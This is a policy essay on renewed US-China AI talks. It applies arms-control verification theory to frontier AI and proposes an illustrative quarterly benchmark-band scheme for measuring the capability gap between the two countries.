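The US and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November they agreed that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Talks resumed in 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports a first discussion during that September's trade consultations. Days later, during President Xi's visit to Washington, the two sides agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

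The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said before the November summit in Shenzhen that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He said the dialogue was partly meant to prevent misunderstandings. But exchanging test methods does not mean exchanging results. The incident channel might reveal more, since a report of a serious accident inside a company could give a rival government its first official notice that a model exists.

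Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same article, he argued that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that at the summit Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi called for AI to remain under human control. An international agency with powers of inspection therefore seems out of reach for now. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

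Chinese officials have not publicly offered access to internal models. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson said China wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI but was also willing to keep talking to Washington. China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* of July 2025 called for risk testing and for sharing information about threats. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary commitments on safety testing and transparency. Prominent Chinese scientists have gone further, joining Western colleagues at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in calling for governments to register the most capable models. Given this record, China would probably accept shared test methods and a body under the UN more readily than American inspectors.

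*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, July 2026) reported former American officials' view that safety talks could give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. The former officials may have been trying to win over sceptics at home, but a Chinese official could take the same argument as a reason to say less.

### The transparency–security trade-off

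States have faced this problem in arms control for a century. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states often fail to agree on limits that would save both of them money because inspections reveal more than compliance. Fear of cheating alone can't explain these failures, since a state could let inspectors in to show that it was complying. But an inspection has to reassure the rival without revealing enough to give it a military advantage, and sometimes that is impossible.

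In their model, one state promises not to arm and the other watches it. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, the promise can hold without inspections only if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states gain together from the agreement, which limits what the watching state can offer to reward compliance. G is how much better off the cheat would be after arming than after being caught, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

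As a hypothetical example, suppose λ is 10 percent, S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1. The temptation to cheat is then worth 5. If spies and satellites alone would catch 20 percent of attempts, the left side is 2.8 and the agreement fails. If inspections raise detection to 60 percent, the left side rises to 6.4 and the agreement can hold. But the watching state may also learn from inspections how to win a conflict more easily, and it will then want more in return for keeping the peace. If that cuts S to 6, the left side falls to 3.8 and the agreement fails again, even though 60 percent of attempts would still be caught.

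Coe and Vaynman find the same pattern in three periods. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections even though it no longer had illegal weapons to hide, because it thought the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of those years limited large warships, which countries could count through ordinary spying. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor by itself.

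An inspector testing a Chinese company's internal model might learn how many chips the company had and whether any were smuggled. An American company would worry more about the theft of its weights or training methods. Either government might fear that inspectors would help a rival plan sabotage. Weakness is also a reason to refuse inspections, as it was for Britain, so a country that is further behind than people think may be less willing to allow them.

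The theory doesn't fit a public indicator perfectly, because nobody has to promise to stop developing AI. Governments therefore have no limit to cheat on, but they also lose the main reward for openness. A government that gets only a better estimate of its rival will accept much less exposure than one that is ending an expensive arms race.

AI is a hard case even by these standards. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that cooperation becomes harder when outsiders can't easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and when the technology is spread widely through the economy. Both are true of AI. The same model, for example, can write a company's software and attack a rival's network. Arms control is rare but possible. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman's 2026 book argues that the uncertainty following a change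 of leader or social unrest can make agreements possible.

### Ways to reveal less

A developer could disclose only the range, or band, in which a model's score falls. On CAISI's scale, the American frontier recently rose by about 54 points a month, so a 100-point band covers nearly two months of progress. That is precise enough to rule out a two-year gap while revealing almost nothing about how the developer built the model. The Open Skies Treaty similarly let countries photograph each other's territory from aircraft with standard sensors of a fixed resolution, and the country being photographed could inspect the aircraft first (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). The treaty lasted for years, but the United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

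**Publishing results after a fixed delay** would limit what competitors gain from them, because a result loses much of its value after a few months. In Thurnherr's groups, test results likewise become easier to share after a model's release. A fixed delay is better than waiting for a release, because waiting would never reveal a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company meant to keep internal. With a three-month delay, the best models' time horizons would have grown about 1.8-fold by publication, which negotiators could accept more easily than a military could.

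An intermediary could see the sensitive data and publish only a summary, as METR did. This works only if both sides trust the intermediary. In 1999 American officials acknowledged that their spies had worked under cover on UN inspection teams in Iraq, so Beijing may not trust a UN body. Technical limits on what the intermediary can see are safer than a promise of discretion. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) suggests redacted system cards and audit sandboxes (closed environments for testing a system) for AI that governments use in diplomacy. Both could also work for frontier models.

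Bucknall and colleagues examined four areas of safety research and thought verification methods and shared protocols were probably among the best suited to cooperation between rivals. Tests for dangerous abilities in biology or nuclear physics are riskier, because the questions can contain sensitive information.

### An illustration: a quarterly frontier band

The following scheme is an illustration, not an existing proposal, and its numbers are only examples.

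1. Each quarter, an American institute and a Chinese one each write 200 new questions in mathematics, programming and general science, with none on hacking or weapons.
2. On a fixed day, each participating developer runs all 400 questions on its best working model and its best released one, on its own machines and with an agreed limit on tokens. Observers from a neutral operator watch the test but don't see the weights or the data centre.
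3. The developer immediately publishes a cryptographic hash of the answers, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed them later.
4. After three months, the operator publishes four 100-point bands, for each country's best internal model and best released model. It also gives the month in which each country's leading developer began using its internal model.
5. The operator then publishes the questions, so that anyone can repeat the test on released models.

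The operator could be a small office in Singapore. In 2025, Singapore hosted a conference where American and Chinese researchers helped set shared priorities for safety research.

If a model answered half of the 400 questions correctly, chance error would be about five percentage points either way, or about 34 points on CAISI's scale, which is less than three weeks of recent progress. If the American internal model fell in the 1,700–1,800 band and the Chinese one in the 1,300–1,400 band, the gap would be 300 to 500 points, or roughly five and a half to nine months. That range is narrower than the earlier estimate of 5 to 11.5 months based on public evidence, and it would not depend on guessing how long Chinese companies hold models back.

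Developers and governments could cheat in several ways:

- **Entering a weaker model.** A company that wanted to avoid regulation, or a government that wanted to hide its progress, could test the second-best model. If the company released something 200 points better a month later, others would notice, because that is nearly four months of normal progress. They wouldn't notice if it never released the better model.
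- **Leaking the questions.** An institute could pass its half to its own country's developers. American models would then do unusually well on the American half, or Chinese models on the Chinese half. But chance alone could produce a discrepancy of up to about 14 percentage points between two models, so a small leak might take several quarters to detect.
- **Getting outside help.** A company could secretly use experts or another company's model to answer the questions. Observers and computer logs would make this harder.
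- **Keeping the best work elsewhere.** A military laboratory or a company that had not joined could have a stronger model than any participant.

A rival could understate its capability in such a test much more easily than overstate it, so each band would be best read as a minimum. The test would help against bluffing like Khrushchev's, but military planners would still have to allow for hidden capability.

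The two countries could begin by testing only released models. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment, which Bucknall and colleagues credit with helping arms control. For AI, both institutes would run the same questions on Kimi K3 and GPT-5.5 and compare their scores. The Chinese institute would need proper access to the American model, but nobody would have to reveal an unreleased one. Arguing over unreleased models would be pointless unless the institutes could first agree on scores for released ones.
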